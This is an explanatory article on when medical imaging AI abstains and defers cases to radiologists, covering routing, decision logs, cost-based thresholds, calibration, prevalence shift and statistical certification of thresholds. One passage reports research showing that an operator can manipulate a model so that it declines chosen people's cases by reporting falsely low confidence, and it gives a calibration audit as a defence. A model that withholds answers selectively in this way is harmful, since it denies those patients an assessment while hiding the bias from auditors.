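# When medical imaging AI should decline to answer, and how its decisions are logged

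## How an imaging model comes to answer, decline or fail

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other scans for signs of disease. Most current systems are neural networks trained on large collections of images with confirmed diagnoses. The trained network gives each new image a score for how suspicious it looks. Hospitals use that score to mark a region for the radiologist, to move an urgent case up the list or, in a few places, to issue a report of normal findings that no radiologist reads.

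An imaging model can answer every case, or answer only when its confidence is high and leave the rest to a clinician. Withholding an answer because confidence fails a set test is called abstention, or selective prediction in machine learning research. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, argued that medical models need this ability for much the same reason that doctors ask a colleague about an odd case. A case is accepted if the model's answer is released, and deferred if the model abstains and the case goes to a clinician. Coverage is the share of all cases that the model accepts. Higher coverage saves clinicians more work, but it also releases more of the model's mistakes.

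### One chest X-ray from scanner to report

Suppose an adult comes to an emergency department with a cough, and a radiographer takes a frontal chest X-ray. The machine sends the image to the hospital's picture archive in DICOM, the standard format for medical images and their accompanying data. A copy then goes to the AI. ChestView US, a chest X-ray tool from the French company Gleamer, is a typical example. According to its clearance file from the US device regulator, the FDA (2025), a gateway forwards the image automatically, the software analyses it in the cloud, and an annotated copy goes back to the archive or viewer, leaving the original unchanged.

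The software checks each image before analyzing it. HealthPNX, a tool that looks for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), checks the patient's age, the type of scan and the view, according to a copy of its FDA summary on the site Innolitics. An image that fails a check gets a technical rejection. The patient with the cough is an adult and the view is frontal, so this image passes.

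The model then computes its score. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the score used by Vara MG, the breast screening software in the German study PRAIM. The score runs from 0 (as unsuspicious as possible) to 1 (as suspicious as possible) and draws on the woman's earlier mammograms where they exist. It triggers an action only once somebody has chosen a threshold, the score at which the system changes its action. The developers of Vara MG used stored examinations to set one threshold to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and another to raise a warning on about 1.5%. The remaining examinations get neither a tag nor a warning.

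A low score can express high confidence. If the score is a probability of disease, 0.02 is a confident "no" and 0.98 a confident "yes", while a score near 0.5 indicates low confidence. Kompa and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the score itself, which is how much a patient's score would change if developers retrained the model on a slightly different sample of patients. A selection function can use either measure, releasing the answer when confidence reaches the threshold and blocking it otherwise. In a calibrated model, about 80% of cases with a score of 0.8 have the disease, but a model can rank cases well without being calibrated.

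The next step is routing, which determines who reads the case. According to Oxipit's *UKIO 2024 highlights* (2024), the company's chest X-ray product, ChestLink, sorts each study into "normal with high confidence" or "cannot rule out disease". For the normal ones, it writes the final report and removes the study from the radiologist's list. Obvious pneumonias and borderline films both stay on the list, so the radiologist cannot tell them apart from the routing alone.

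That rule is not lawful in the UK, where a human must sign the report, as Nash, Vaz and colleagues explain in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026). They also point out that the profession has no agreed definition of a "normal" chest X-ray. A normal film for a healthy young patient may differ from one for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease, so two products that both clear "normal" films can be using different definitions.

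If the score for the patient with the cough is below the threshold for "normal", the film stays on the list, and a radiologist reads it and writes the report. The last step is an entry in the decision log, a case-by-case record of what the system received, what it output or withheld, why, and what happened next. The log has to include refusals as well as answers. With a log of only 545 normal reports, nobody could tell whether the system had answered half of the department's films or a twentieth of them, or go back to the unanswered films to find out what was wrong with them.

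### Four situations that look like "no answer"

A case may lack an AI verdict for any of four reasons, which call for different reactions from the radiologist.

In abstention proper, the model runs but its confidence is too low for it to answer, which indicates that the image was hard for the model. Kompa and colleagues note that the software could still display the model's output when the model abstains, and that the purpose of abstaining is to tell a human that the case needs their attention.

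A technical rejection doesn't indicate whether the patient is well or ill. The system returns no result because the image was unsuitable, fell outside the intended use or could not be processed. ChestView US distinguishes this from a clean result by displaying "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" when the software ran and found no region of interest, and "OUT OF SCOPE", with a reason, when it could not process the examination. The FDA file for Milvue's SmartChest describes similar labels. "CASE PROCESSED" means the study ran without a flag, while "NOT PROCESSED" applies to studies that include a side view or a patient of the wrong age, for example. SmartChest also reports how many images it received and how many it processed.

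Patients can be harmed when staff mistake a scan the AI never assessed for one it rated low priority. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes a hypothetical hospital that uses AI to push abnormal head scans to the top of the reading list. The tool does not cover children, so when a child with a brain haemorrhage is scanned, it does not assess the scan and raises no flag. The radiographer notices the abnormality but assumes that the AI will prioritise the scan. Everyone involved takes the missing flag to mean that the scan is low priority, and the report comes hours late.

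Sometimes the software computes a score that the radiologist doesn't see. In PRAIM the software computed predictions for every woman, but only radiologists who opened the AI-supported viewer saw them. Even in that viewer, the warning on a highly suspicious examination appeared only after the radiologist had called the examination unsuspicious. Hospitals also hide scores on purpose when they test a product, which the Royal College of Radiologists calls shadow mode. A prospective study that runs the AI on live cases and keeps its output away from care is called a silent trial. Under DICOM's *Service Class Specifications* (2026), a results file can carry findings marked "Not for Presentation", which later software may use but the viewer should not show. A log needs to distinguish a hidden score from a missing one, because an auditor can recover the hidden score afterwards and compare it with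 the diagnosis.

In the remaining situation, triage, the AI changes the order or number of readings and gives no verdict that could replace one. Under US rules, triage software "does not remove cases from a reading queue", according to the regulation text reproduced by FindLaw. Annalise Enterprise, a chest X-ray triage tool in a clearance file from the FDA (2025), can raise a study's priority but never lowers it. An unflagged study therefore waits its usual turn, and the SmartChest file warns users against treating an unflagged study as clear. In breast screening, triage can also set the number of readers. The MASAI trial, as Eisemann and colleagues describe it, used AI to send each examination to one or two radiologists.

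The standard summary codes for computer-aided detection distinguish a crash from a clean film, but none of them represents low-confidence abstention. DICOM's *CID 6047 CAD Processing and Finding Summary* (2026) lists five codes, which combine whether all, some or none of the algorithms succeeded with whether they produced findings. The list is closed to additions. In chest reports, the code records whether and why the findings section is empty, according to DICOM's *TID 4101 Chest CAD Findings Summary* (2026). A model that ran properly but withheld its only finding because it was doubtful would seem to belong under "All algorithms succeeded; without findings", together with the clean films, unless the maker records the abstention elsewhere in the file.

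### Whole examinations, single findings and two kinds of acceptance

ChestLink accepts or defers a whole examination. A system that looks for several types of finding can also abstain on just one of them, for example by ruling out fluid around the lung but withholding its answer about a possible nodule. ChestView US comes close to this, with two thresholds for the four types of finding it looks for. It draws a solid box around a region above the upper threshold, a dotted box around one between the two thresholds, and no box around one below the lower threshold. A dotted box is still a hedged answer, but if the software hid those boxes and referred the questions to a radiologist, it would be abstaining on individual findings.

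Coverage depends a good deal on whether it is measured by question or by examination. If an AI is given ten examinations with four questions each and abstains on one question in every examination, it answers 30 of the 40 questions, a coverage of 75%. But if an examination counts as covered only when the AI answers all four questions, coverage is zero.

Acceptance also comes in two forms, "confident normal" and "confident suspicious". The developers of Vara MG built a separate model for each, tuning the "normal" model to miss as few cancers as possible and the "suspicious" model to raise few false alarms. If the software wrongly tags an examination as suspicious, a radiologist looks again, and further tests usually clear the patient. If it wrongly tags one as normal, the error can be caught only if someone still reads the examination. PRAIM's radiologists did, so they had a chance to catch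 such errors. With ChestLink nobody reads the film, and the mistake can stay unknown until the patient comes back ill. A single accuracy figure for all "confident" cases combines these two risks.

### Sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and prevalence

The usual measures of diagnostic accuracy all come from one table of counts. The invented figures below describe 1,000 chest X-rays and a system that, like ChestLink, either clears a film as normal or leaves it for a radiologist.

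| | Disease present | Disease absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for the radiologist | 95 | 360 | 455 |
| Cleared as normal | 5 | 540 | 545 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whose films the system did not clear, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whose films it did clear, 540 of 900, or 60%. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared films that were normal, 540 of 545, or 99.1%. Positive predictive value is the share of films not cleared that came from diseased patients, 95 of 455, or about 21%.

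For a system that issues only normal reports, the second row contains all the accepted cases. Coverage is 54.5%, and the selective risk, which is the error rate among accepted cases, is 5 in 545, or 0.9%. This equals 100% minus the negative predictive value.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other. The file for Annalise Enterprise lists five possible thresholds for pneumothorax, from 0.200 to 0.400, and each step up lowers the sensitivity and raises the specificity. Predictive values also change with prevalence, even with the same model and threshold. Published figures for the prevalence of disease in chest X-rays range from 1% to 20%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. At the sensitivity and specificity given in the table, the negative predictive value would be about 98.0% at 20% prevalence and 99.9% at 1%. But at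 1% prevalence, even a program that called every film normal without analysing it would have a negative predictive value of 99%, with a sensitivity of zero.

Abstention complicates the ordinary table, which has no row for cases without an answer. Suppose a different model, which issues both normal and suspicious answers, defers 40 of 100 diseased patients and correctly flags 57 of the other 60. Its sensitivity is 95% among accepted cases and 57% among all patients with the disease. Both figures are correct, but the second includes the 40 deferred patients, whom clinicians still have to assess.

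### Double reading, recall and interval cancer

Much of the evidence comes from breast screening, where radiologists read very large numbers of mammograms from women without symptoms, and most of the images show no cancer. Many programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists assess each examination independently. In the German programme, as Eisemann and colleagues describe it, each woman has four images taken, two of each breast. If either reader finds something suspicious, both readers discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference. If the conference still considers the finding suspicious, the programme recalls the woman, meaning it invites her back for more tests, such as ultrasound or magnetic resonance imaging. Some women go on to have a biopsy. Most recalled women turn out not to have cancer, so programmes monitor the recall rate as well as the number of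 cancers they detect.

An AI system can be used in more ways in double reading than on a chest X-ray list. It can replace one of the two readers, replace both, or warn them when they disagree with it.

An interval cancer is a breast cancer diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due, often because the woman has noticed a lump. Some were visible on the earlier mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew quickly after it and no reader could have found them. A woman with a normal result does not have a biopsy, so a wrong "normal" usually shows up only as an interval cancer or as a cancer at the next screening round. Both take years to count, whereas counts of recalls and screen-detected cancers are available within months.

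## The theory of declining: costs, coverage, calibration and guarantees

The developers of Vara MG set their thresholds so that the software would tag a chosen share of examinations. A hospital can also calculate a threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake. Chow's 1970 paper did this for recognition systems in general, and *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) treats it as the starting point of the literature on abstention.

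### When deferring costs less than answering

Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a probability p of disease, and suppose for now that p is correct. If the model reports the film as normal, it will be wrong with probability p, so the expected cost is p times the cost of a miss. If it reports the film as suspicious, the expected cost is (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Deferring also has a cost, mainly a clinician's time. Chow's rule is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, so the model should defer when deferring costs less than either report.

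In this example, a miss carries a penalty of 100, a false alarm 5 and a deferral 1. These figures are invented, and only their ratios matter. If p is the probability that a film is abnormal, deferring has a lower expected penalty than reporting "normal" when 1 < 100p, or p > 0.01. It has a lower expected penalty than reporting "suspicious" when 1 < 5(1 − p), or p < 0.8. The model should therefore defer every film with p between 0.01 and 0.8.

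| Probability of disease | Expected cost of "normal" | Expected cost of "suspicious" | Cost of deferring | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 4.99 | 1 | Report normal |
| 0.05 | 5 | 4.75 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2.5 | 1 | Defer |
| 0.9 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | Report suspicious |

The band is lopsided because a miss costs twenty times as much as a false alarm. The model should defer a film with a 5% chance of disease, even though the film is probably normal. The band also depends on how busy the clinicians are, because that affects the cost of a deferral. If a deferral costs 2, the band narrows to probabilities between 0.02 and 0.6. If it costs more than about 4.8, the band disappears and the model should answer every case, switching from "normal" to "suspicious" at a probability of about 0.048.

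Textbook versions of the rule usually give both kinds of error the same cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of rejecting at 0.2, so the model answers only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. It also points out that the rule doesn't need the exact probability, since a p of 0.88 leads to the same answer as a p of 0.96. The cost of deferral can also vary from case to case, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A hospital might set a higher cost for a deferral at three in the morning, when one radiologist covers the whole site.

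The rule is hard to apply for two reasons. First, somebody has to choose the costs, and there is no obvious way to measure how many false alarms are as bad as one missed cancer. A department that sets the cost of a miss at 1,000 instead of 100 would let the model clear only films with p below 0.001. Second, the rule requires true probabilities, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says are impossible to know exactly in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues found Chow's rule does badly when the estimated probabilities are far off. They set a separate threshold for each class instead, which is roughly what Vara MG does with its separate "normal" and "suspicious" models.

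### Adding the reader's own mistakes

The fixed deferral cost of 1 assumes that whoever takes over the case never errs. Readers do err, so the cost of deferral should include their expected errors. Suppose a radiologist misses 10% of diseased films and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy ones. Deferring then costs 1 for the time, plus 100 × 0.1 × p for possible misses, plus 5 × 0.1 × (1 − p) for possible false alarms, or 1.5 + 9.5p in total. The range of p for which the model should defer shrinks from 0.01–0.8 to about 0.017–0.24.

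Most of the change is at the upper end. A film with p = 0.5 has an expected cost of 2.5 if the model calls it suspicious and 6.25 if it goes to this reader, who may wrongly dismiss it. The arithmetic assumes that a "suspicious" answer leads straight to further tests and that nobody can overrule it. It also assumes that the reader has the same error rates on easy and hard films, which is surely wrong. A realistic version would need the reader's accuracy on each type of case.

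Research on learning to defer tries to estimate that. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define the loss of the whole system, counting the model's errors on the cases it keeps and the expert's errors on the cases it passes on. If every error counts equally and the expert's time is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that case. If the loss from deferring is constant, the problem reduces to Chow's.

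One method trains the classifier together with the part that decides whether the model or the expert answers. A network that sorts images into ten classes gets an eleventh output for "defer". During training, raising the output for the correct class lowers the loss on every case, while raising the "defer" output lowers it only on cases the expert got right.

Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier alone can fail when it is too simple to do well on every case. In this approach, a second model predicts whether the expert will be right, and the case goes to the expert if the second model's confidence in the expert is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own answer. If the expert is already perfect on one group of cases, the classifier should use its limited capacity on the other group, but a classifier trained alone is fitted to both. In 200 trials on artificial data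 with this structure, joint training beat the confidence comparison by 6.4 percentage points on average.

Joint training can also mean more work for people. In a test on small everyday photographs, Mozannar and Sontag simulated a human by drawing from the labels that crowdworkers had given each picture, which were right about 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the simulated human and the model together reached 96.3% accuracy, and the model answered 52% of the pictures. With the confidence comparison, the model answered 79%, but accuracy was only 95.1%, about the same as the human alone. Which method is preferable depends on the penalty for each deferral, and the experiment did not set one.

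They also applied the method to CheXpert, a public collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays, deciding separately for each of five findings whether to defer. The experts were again simulated, so this work supports the mathematics more than any claim about radiologists. A hospital using the method would need a record of its own readers' decisions on cases with a known diagnosis, and would presumably have to refit the system when the readers changed. Readers may also have information that the model lacks, such as the patient's history, which makes it hard for the model to identify the cases in which they would do better. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) surveys extensions to several experts, which would suit a department choosing between a general radiologist and a specialist.

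### Coverage, selective risk and the curve between them

Because costs are hard to agree on, developers often set an error target, usually for selective risk, and then accept as many cases as it allows, which determines the coverage. Kompa and colleagues note that a rule based on costs can be converted into one based on a target, and vice versa.

A risk–coverage curve shows how a model's error rate changes with the share of cases it accepts. To draw one, a researcher ranks the test cases by confidence, accepts them one at a time from most to least confident, and after each step plots the error rate among the accepted cases (selective risk) against the share accepted (coverage). The area under the curve is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage, so a lower area is better.

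Three models that each get two of ten answers wrong all have an accuracy of 80%, but they can differ in how useful they are for abstaining. In the first, the wrong answers have the lowest confidence, so selective risk is zero up to 80% coverage, 11% at 90% and 20% at full coverage, with an average of about 3% over the ten points. In the second, confidence is unrelated to correctness, and the expected risk is 20% at every level of coverage. In the third, the wrong answers have the highest confidence, and the average risk is about 49%. Only the first model is useful for abstaining. The area under the curve is still a crude summary, since a hospital runs at one threshold and may never use most of the curve.

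Raising the confidence threshold doesn't always make the remaining answers more accurate. Doku proves that selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there is no "inversion zone", a band of confidence in which answers are more accurate than those above it. If a model is confidently wrong about films from one old portable machine, for example, a stricter threshold can discard correct answers while leaving those errors in place. Doku recommends checking held-out data for inversion zones before turning abstention on.

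*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures how far a model's curve lies from the ideal one, in which every wrong answer ranks below every right one. It divides the gap into five parts: noise that no model could resolve, the model's own limits, ranking errors, statistical error from a finite sample, and a remainder. In its experiments, noise and limited model capacity produced large gaps, and a better threshold removes neither cause.

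Selective risk can be very low even when the system misses many cancers. Suppose an AI screens 10,000 examinations, 100 of which show cancer. It accepts 6,000 as normal, and 6 of those women have cancer. Coverage is 60% and selective risk is 6 in 6,000, or 0.1%. But nobody reads the accepted examinations, so the system misses 6 of the 100 cancers, or 6%. The two percentages differ so much because cancer is rare. Accepting 6,000 examinations at random would have given a selective risk of only 1%, with 60 cancers missed.

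A programme therefore needs both figures, along with an estimate of how many of the 6 cancers its readers would have missed anyway. Even if readers would have found all 6, at a cost of 100 per missed cancer and 1 per reading, the misses cost 600, against 6,000 for reading all the accepted examinations. Under Chow's rule, however, each examination should be accepted only if its own probability of cancer is below 0.01. The selective risk of 0.1% is an average, so accepted examinations near the threshold could have a much higher probability and might have been worth a reader's time.

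### Calibration and how to repair it

Chow's thresholds of 0.01 and 0.8 are probabilities, so they work only if the model's scores are also probabilities. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a model as perfectly calibrated if, among all predictions it makes with confidence c, a fraction c are correct, where confidence refers to whichever answer the model gives.

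A reliability diagram compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. The researcher sorts predictions into bins by confidence, for example 0.8 to 0.9, and plots the accuracy in each bin against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many cases each bin holds.

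Expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them (85%) are right. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.70, and 28 of them (70%) are right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which here is 10 points.

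Averages of this sort are a poor guide to calibration near a threshold close to zero. Guo and colleagues used 15 equal bins, so the lowest covers scores from 0 to about 0.067. A screening system might set its "normal" threshold at 0.01, and its scores could be badly miscalibrated on either side of that threshold without much effect on the average. Anyone who wants to use Chow's rule at 0.01 needs much narrower bins for the lowest scores and many labelled cases to fill them.

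Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks were usually overconfident, while a small network of an older design was well calibrated. On most of their datasets the expected calibration error was between 4% and 10%. They attribute the overconfidence to training that continues after the network already classifies nearly all its training images correctly, when it can lower its loss only by becoming more confident. In one run this extra training cut the network's error rate on new images from 29% to 27% but made its probabilities less accurate.

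Temperature scaling is the usual way to correct a network's miscalibrated probabilities. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number, the temperature, before they are converted to probabilities. The developer chooses the temperature that best fits a set of held-out labelled cases. According to *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024), the best temperature is typically above 1, because networks are commonly overconfident. For a model with two classes, a temperature of 2 halves the log-odds, which turns a score of 0.98 into 0.875 and a score of 0.90 into 0.75. In Guo and colleagues' tests on a set of photographs in 100 classes, the method cut one network's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3% without changing any of its answers.

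### Why a calibrated model may be unable to abstain

In the two-class example, the film that scored 0.98 still ranks above the film that scored 0.90 after the repair. If the order stays the same, so does the risk–coverage curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* reaches the same conclusion for any correction that preserves order, and in its experiments temperature scaling improved calibration but not the ranking.

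Good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective abstention. A model that gives every film a confidence of 0.9 and is right on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of zero. But it cannot abstain selectively, because any threshold accepts either all the films or none. Another model has inflated scores. Its answers with a confidence of 0.999 are right 98% of the time, those at 0.99 are right 85% of the time, and those at 0.95 only 60%. A threshold of 0.995 still picks out the group that is 98% accurate, even though the scores are poor estimates of the probability of being right.

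A developer who sets the threshold by counting errors on labelled cases doesn't need the model's scores to be calibrated. Calibration matters when the threshold is calculated from costs, when a clinician reads the score as a probability, or when a routing rule compares the model's chance of being right with a human reader's.

To improve the ranking, the developer needs a confidence signal that adds new information. Kompa and colleagues describe training several networks and measuring how much they disagree, or switching off random parts of one network and repeating the prediction. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, gets a similar signal with less computation from copies of a single network saved at different stages of training.

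Rabanser also shows that an operator can manipulate a model so that it reports low confidence for chosen people and declines their cases, while its accuracy stays high. Part of the proposed defence is a calibration audit, since answers given with artificially low confidence will be right more often than their scores imply. In a hospital, this audit would be possible only if someone had kept the confidence scores for the refused cases.

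### What happens when disease becomes rarer

A model that is well calibrated in one place can be badly calibrated in another if the disease is more or less common there. Suppose developers calibrate a model in a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease, and a screening programme with a prevalence of 1% then adopts it. Diseased films look the same in both places, as do healthy ones, but the prevalence differs. Kompa and colleagues call this label shift.

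Suppose the software gives a film a score of 0.5, which means odds of disease of 1 to 1. In the clinic, the odds before anyone looked at the film were 1 to 9, so its appearance must have multiplied them by 9. In the screening programme, the starting odds are 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08, but the software still displays 0.5.

The correct thresholds shift in the same way. To act at true probabilities of 0.01 and 0.8, the programme would have to defer films with scores between 0.10 and about 0.98. If it left the settings at 0.01 and 0.8, it would send readers many films that were safe to clear and label films "suspicious" with only about a 27% chance of disease. Temperature scaling alone cannot correct this, because it leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5. The correction has to add a constant to the log-odds, which the related method of Platt scaling can do. The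 change in prevalence does not alter the ranking of the films.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examined 30 medical image classification tasks and found that a change in prevalence left the scores miscalibrated, the old decision rule suboptimal and the original performance figures misleading. It proposes estimating the prevalence at the new site, recalibrating the scores, and then setting the decision rule and the validation measure to match. This correction works if only the prevalence has changed, but fails if a new scanner or a different mix of patients changes the images too. Services already in operation have had to reset their thresholds.

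### How to certify a threshold

A threshold that gave a selective risk of 0.8% on 500 past cases may do worse on the next 500, partly because it was chosen for doing well on the first set. Certification replaces the observed error rate with an upper bound. Certified coverage is the coverage of a threshold that has passed certification, and it can be far lower than the observed results suggest. It also can't be inferred from the usual measures of ranking and calibration, as Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) found for medical question answering in *Adapt or Calibrate?*.

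When applied to abstention, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test.

1. The developer freezes the model and collects labelled cases that played no part in training it.
2. Before looking at the results, the developer fixes a tolerance, such as a selective risk of 1%, and an acceptable chance of a false certificate, such as 5%.
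3. The developer lists the candidate thresholds. For each one, the starting assumption is that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true selective risk is above 1%.
4. For each threshold, the developer counts the accepted cases and the errors among them, then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true risk were exactly 1%. This is an ordinary binomial probability.
5. If the probability is small enough, the threshold passes. Because testing many thresholds gives luck many chances, the developer has to correct for their number.
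6. Among the thresholds that pass, the developer may choose the one with the highest coverage. If none passes, there is no certificate.

The calculation in step 4 is short when there are no errors. If the true risk were 1%, the chance of n accepted cases in a row without an error would be 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. For a risk of 0.1%, it takes 2,995 cases. Each error increases the number of cases needed.

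| Errors among the accepted cases | Accepted cases needed to certify 1% | Accepted cases needed to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |

These counts are for 95% confidence and a single threshold fixed in advance. The simplest correction for several thresholds, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of thresholds. With 100 candidates, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, and the counts for zero errors rise to 757 and 7,598. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid much of this increase by testing the thresholds in a fixed order, from the most promising to the least, and stopping at the first failure. This needs no correction, provided the developer chose the order without looking at the labelled results. If the first threshold is so strict that it accepts only 100 cases, it cannot pass a test for a 1% error rate even with no errors,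 and the procedure stops with nothing certified.

The counts refer to accepted cases, so a system with 60% coverage needs about 500 labelled cases for the 1% certificate and about 5,000 for 0.1%. In breast screening, confirming a label of "no cancer" takes years of follow-up. In the earlier example, 6 cancers among 6,000 accepted examinations give an observed risk of 0.1%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is nearly 0.2%, so the programme could certify 0.2% but not 0.1%.

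A programme might prefer to bound the share of cancers that the AI clears, but this takes far more data. To certify with 95% confidence that the AI clears fewer than 1% of cancers, the programme needs a sample of 299 cancers, none of which the AI cleared. At a prevalence of 1%, finding that many cancers takes about 29,900 examinations.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the method's guarantee holds regardless of how well the model fits. A poor model should end up with low coverage or no certificate, and only rarely with a false certificate. However, a certificate for selective risk does not guarantee a particular workload. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) observes that earlier methods bound the risk but not the share of cases accepted, so the coverage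 that comes with a certificate is usually just an estimate.

### Guarantees on average: conformal risk control

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that needs fewer labels but gives a weaker guarantee. It suits losses that never rise as the system becomes more cautious. The share of cancers cleared as normal is one such loss, because a stricter threshold for "normal" cannot increase it.

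At each setting, the developer adds up the losses on the n labelled cases, adds the worst possible loss for one imaginary case, and divides the total by n + 1. The developer then chooses the least cautious setting at which this padded average is within the tolerance. The imaginary case stands in for the next patient, whose result is unknown. The proof assumes that this patient comes from the same population as the labelled ones, so that any of the n + 1 cases was equally likely to be the new one.

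The padding also sets a minimum sample size. *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives this minimum as the worst possible loss divided by the tolerance, minus one. For a loss between 0 and 1, that is 99 cases for a tolerance of 1% and 999 for 0.1%, about a third of what Learn-then-Test needs when the sample contains no errors.

The saving comes from averaging over all the labelled sets that the developer might have drawn. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a target of missing no more than 10% of the polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits must have gone over 10%. A hospital calibrates its system only once, and its split may be one of those. Learn-then-Test is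 designed for that situation, since at most 5% of its certificates should be false.

Selective risk does not fit the original conformal method because it can rise or fall as the threshold loosens. For example, a strict threshold might accept 100 cases with 1 error, a risk of 1%, while a looser one accepts 1,000 cases with 2 errors, a risk of 0.2%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) attributes this difficulty to the number of errors and the number of accepted cases both changing with the threshold. It replaces the ratio of the two with a sum. At a tolerance of 1%, each accepted error adds 0.99, each accepted correct answer subtracts 0.01, and a deferred case adds nothing. Selective risk is within the tolerance when the expected sum is zero or less, so one error has to be offset by 99 correct answers.

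Even in this form, the loss can rise or fall as the threshold increases, and recent work has looked for guarantees that hold despite this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the average guarantee still holds, with a small correction, if removing one labelled case barely changes the threshold that the method selects. A model that ranks its cases reasonably well tends to meet that condition. In a test with 1,000 labelled everyday photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the uncorrected method landed just below the target and the corrected one slightly above. Learn-then-Test, which gives a stronger guarantee, was much more conservative and had lower coverage. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) adds that a finer grid of candidate thresholds needs more labelled cases for the same reliability.

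### Where the guarantees stop

All of these guarantees assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. Conformal methods require exchangeability, which means that the old and new cases were equally likely to have appeared in any order. Learn-then-Test assumes that the labelled cases are independent draws from one population. A new scanner, a change in who gets referred or an update to the model breaks the resemblance between old and new cases, and the guarantee no longer applies. Four views of the same woman are also not four independent cases. If a developer counts images instead of patients, 299 images may represent only about 75 patients, and the bound will be too optimistic.

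The certificate also depends on accurate labels. If nobody followed up the women whom the AI cleared, some errors will be recorded as correct answers, and the calculation has no way to identify them.

The bound is also an average over everyone accepted. Kompa and colleagues compare this to giving a patient the average five-year survival for a cancer when the patient wants a forecast for their own case. They report that conformal methods cannot, in general, give a guarantee for each individual without assumptions about the data.

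An average can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 5,400 of the 6,000 accepted women have breasts that are easy to image, with 1 cancer among them, while 600 have dense tissue, with 5 cancers. The overall selective risk is still 0.1%, but for the women with dense tissue it is 0.83%, about 45 times the rate in the other group. Deferral can widen such gaps. In an experiment on flagging offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag paired a classifier with a simulated expert who treated two dialects almost equally, and compared their confidence to decide which one would judge each tweet. The difference in false-alarm rates between the dialects was 0.23 for the classifier alone and 0.45 for the pair.

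A hospital can certify each group separately, but every group then needs its own labelled cases. To certify a rate of 0.1% for women with dense breasts, the hospital would need 2,995 accepted examinations from them with no cancers. In the example, it has 600 examinations and 5 cancers.

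## Tests on stored images: does confidence find the errors?

Stored images with known diagnoses are the easiest way to test whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers train a model on part of a collection, run it on the rest and measure how far the error rate falls when they remove the least confident answers.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) tested a model on 1,000 MRI images, each showing one of three types of tumour or none. The model classified 966 correctly. A confidence rule then withheld 18 answers, 12 of which were wrong, leaving 22 errors among the 982 accepted images. Coverage was 98.2%, and selective risk fell from 3.4% to 2.24%.

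Withholding 18 answers at random would have left the error rate at about 3.4%, while withholding 18 wrong answers would have left 16 errors, or 1.63%. The actual rule achieved about two-thirds of that possible reduction. Two in three withheld answers were wrong, compared with about one in 45 accepted answers, so low confidence did point to errors. But the rule still accepted nearly two-thirds of the errors because the model was confident about them.

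In 33 of the 34 errors, the model classified one type of tumour as another. In the most dangerous error, it classified a tumour as "no tumour". Nobody can check whether the rule caught that error, because the predictions for individual images no longer exist. The records also don't show which images Alshamlan used to choose the thresholds. If they were the test images, the result is too optimistic.

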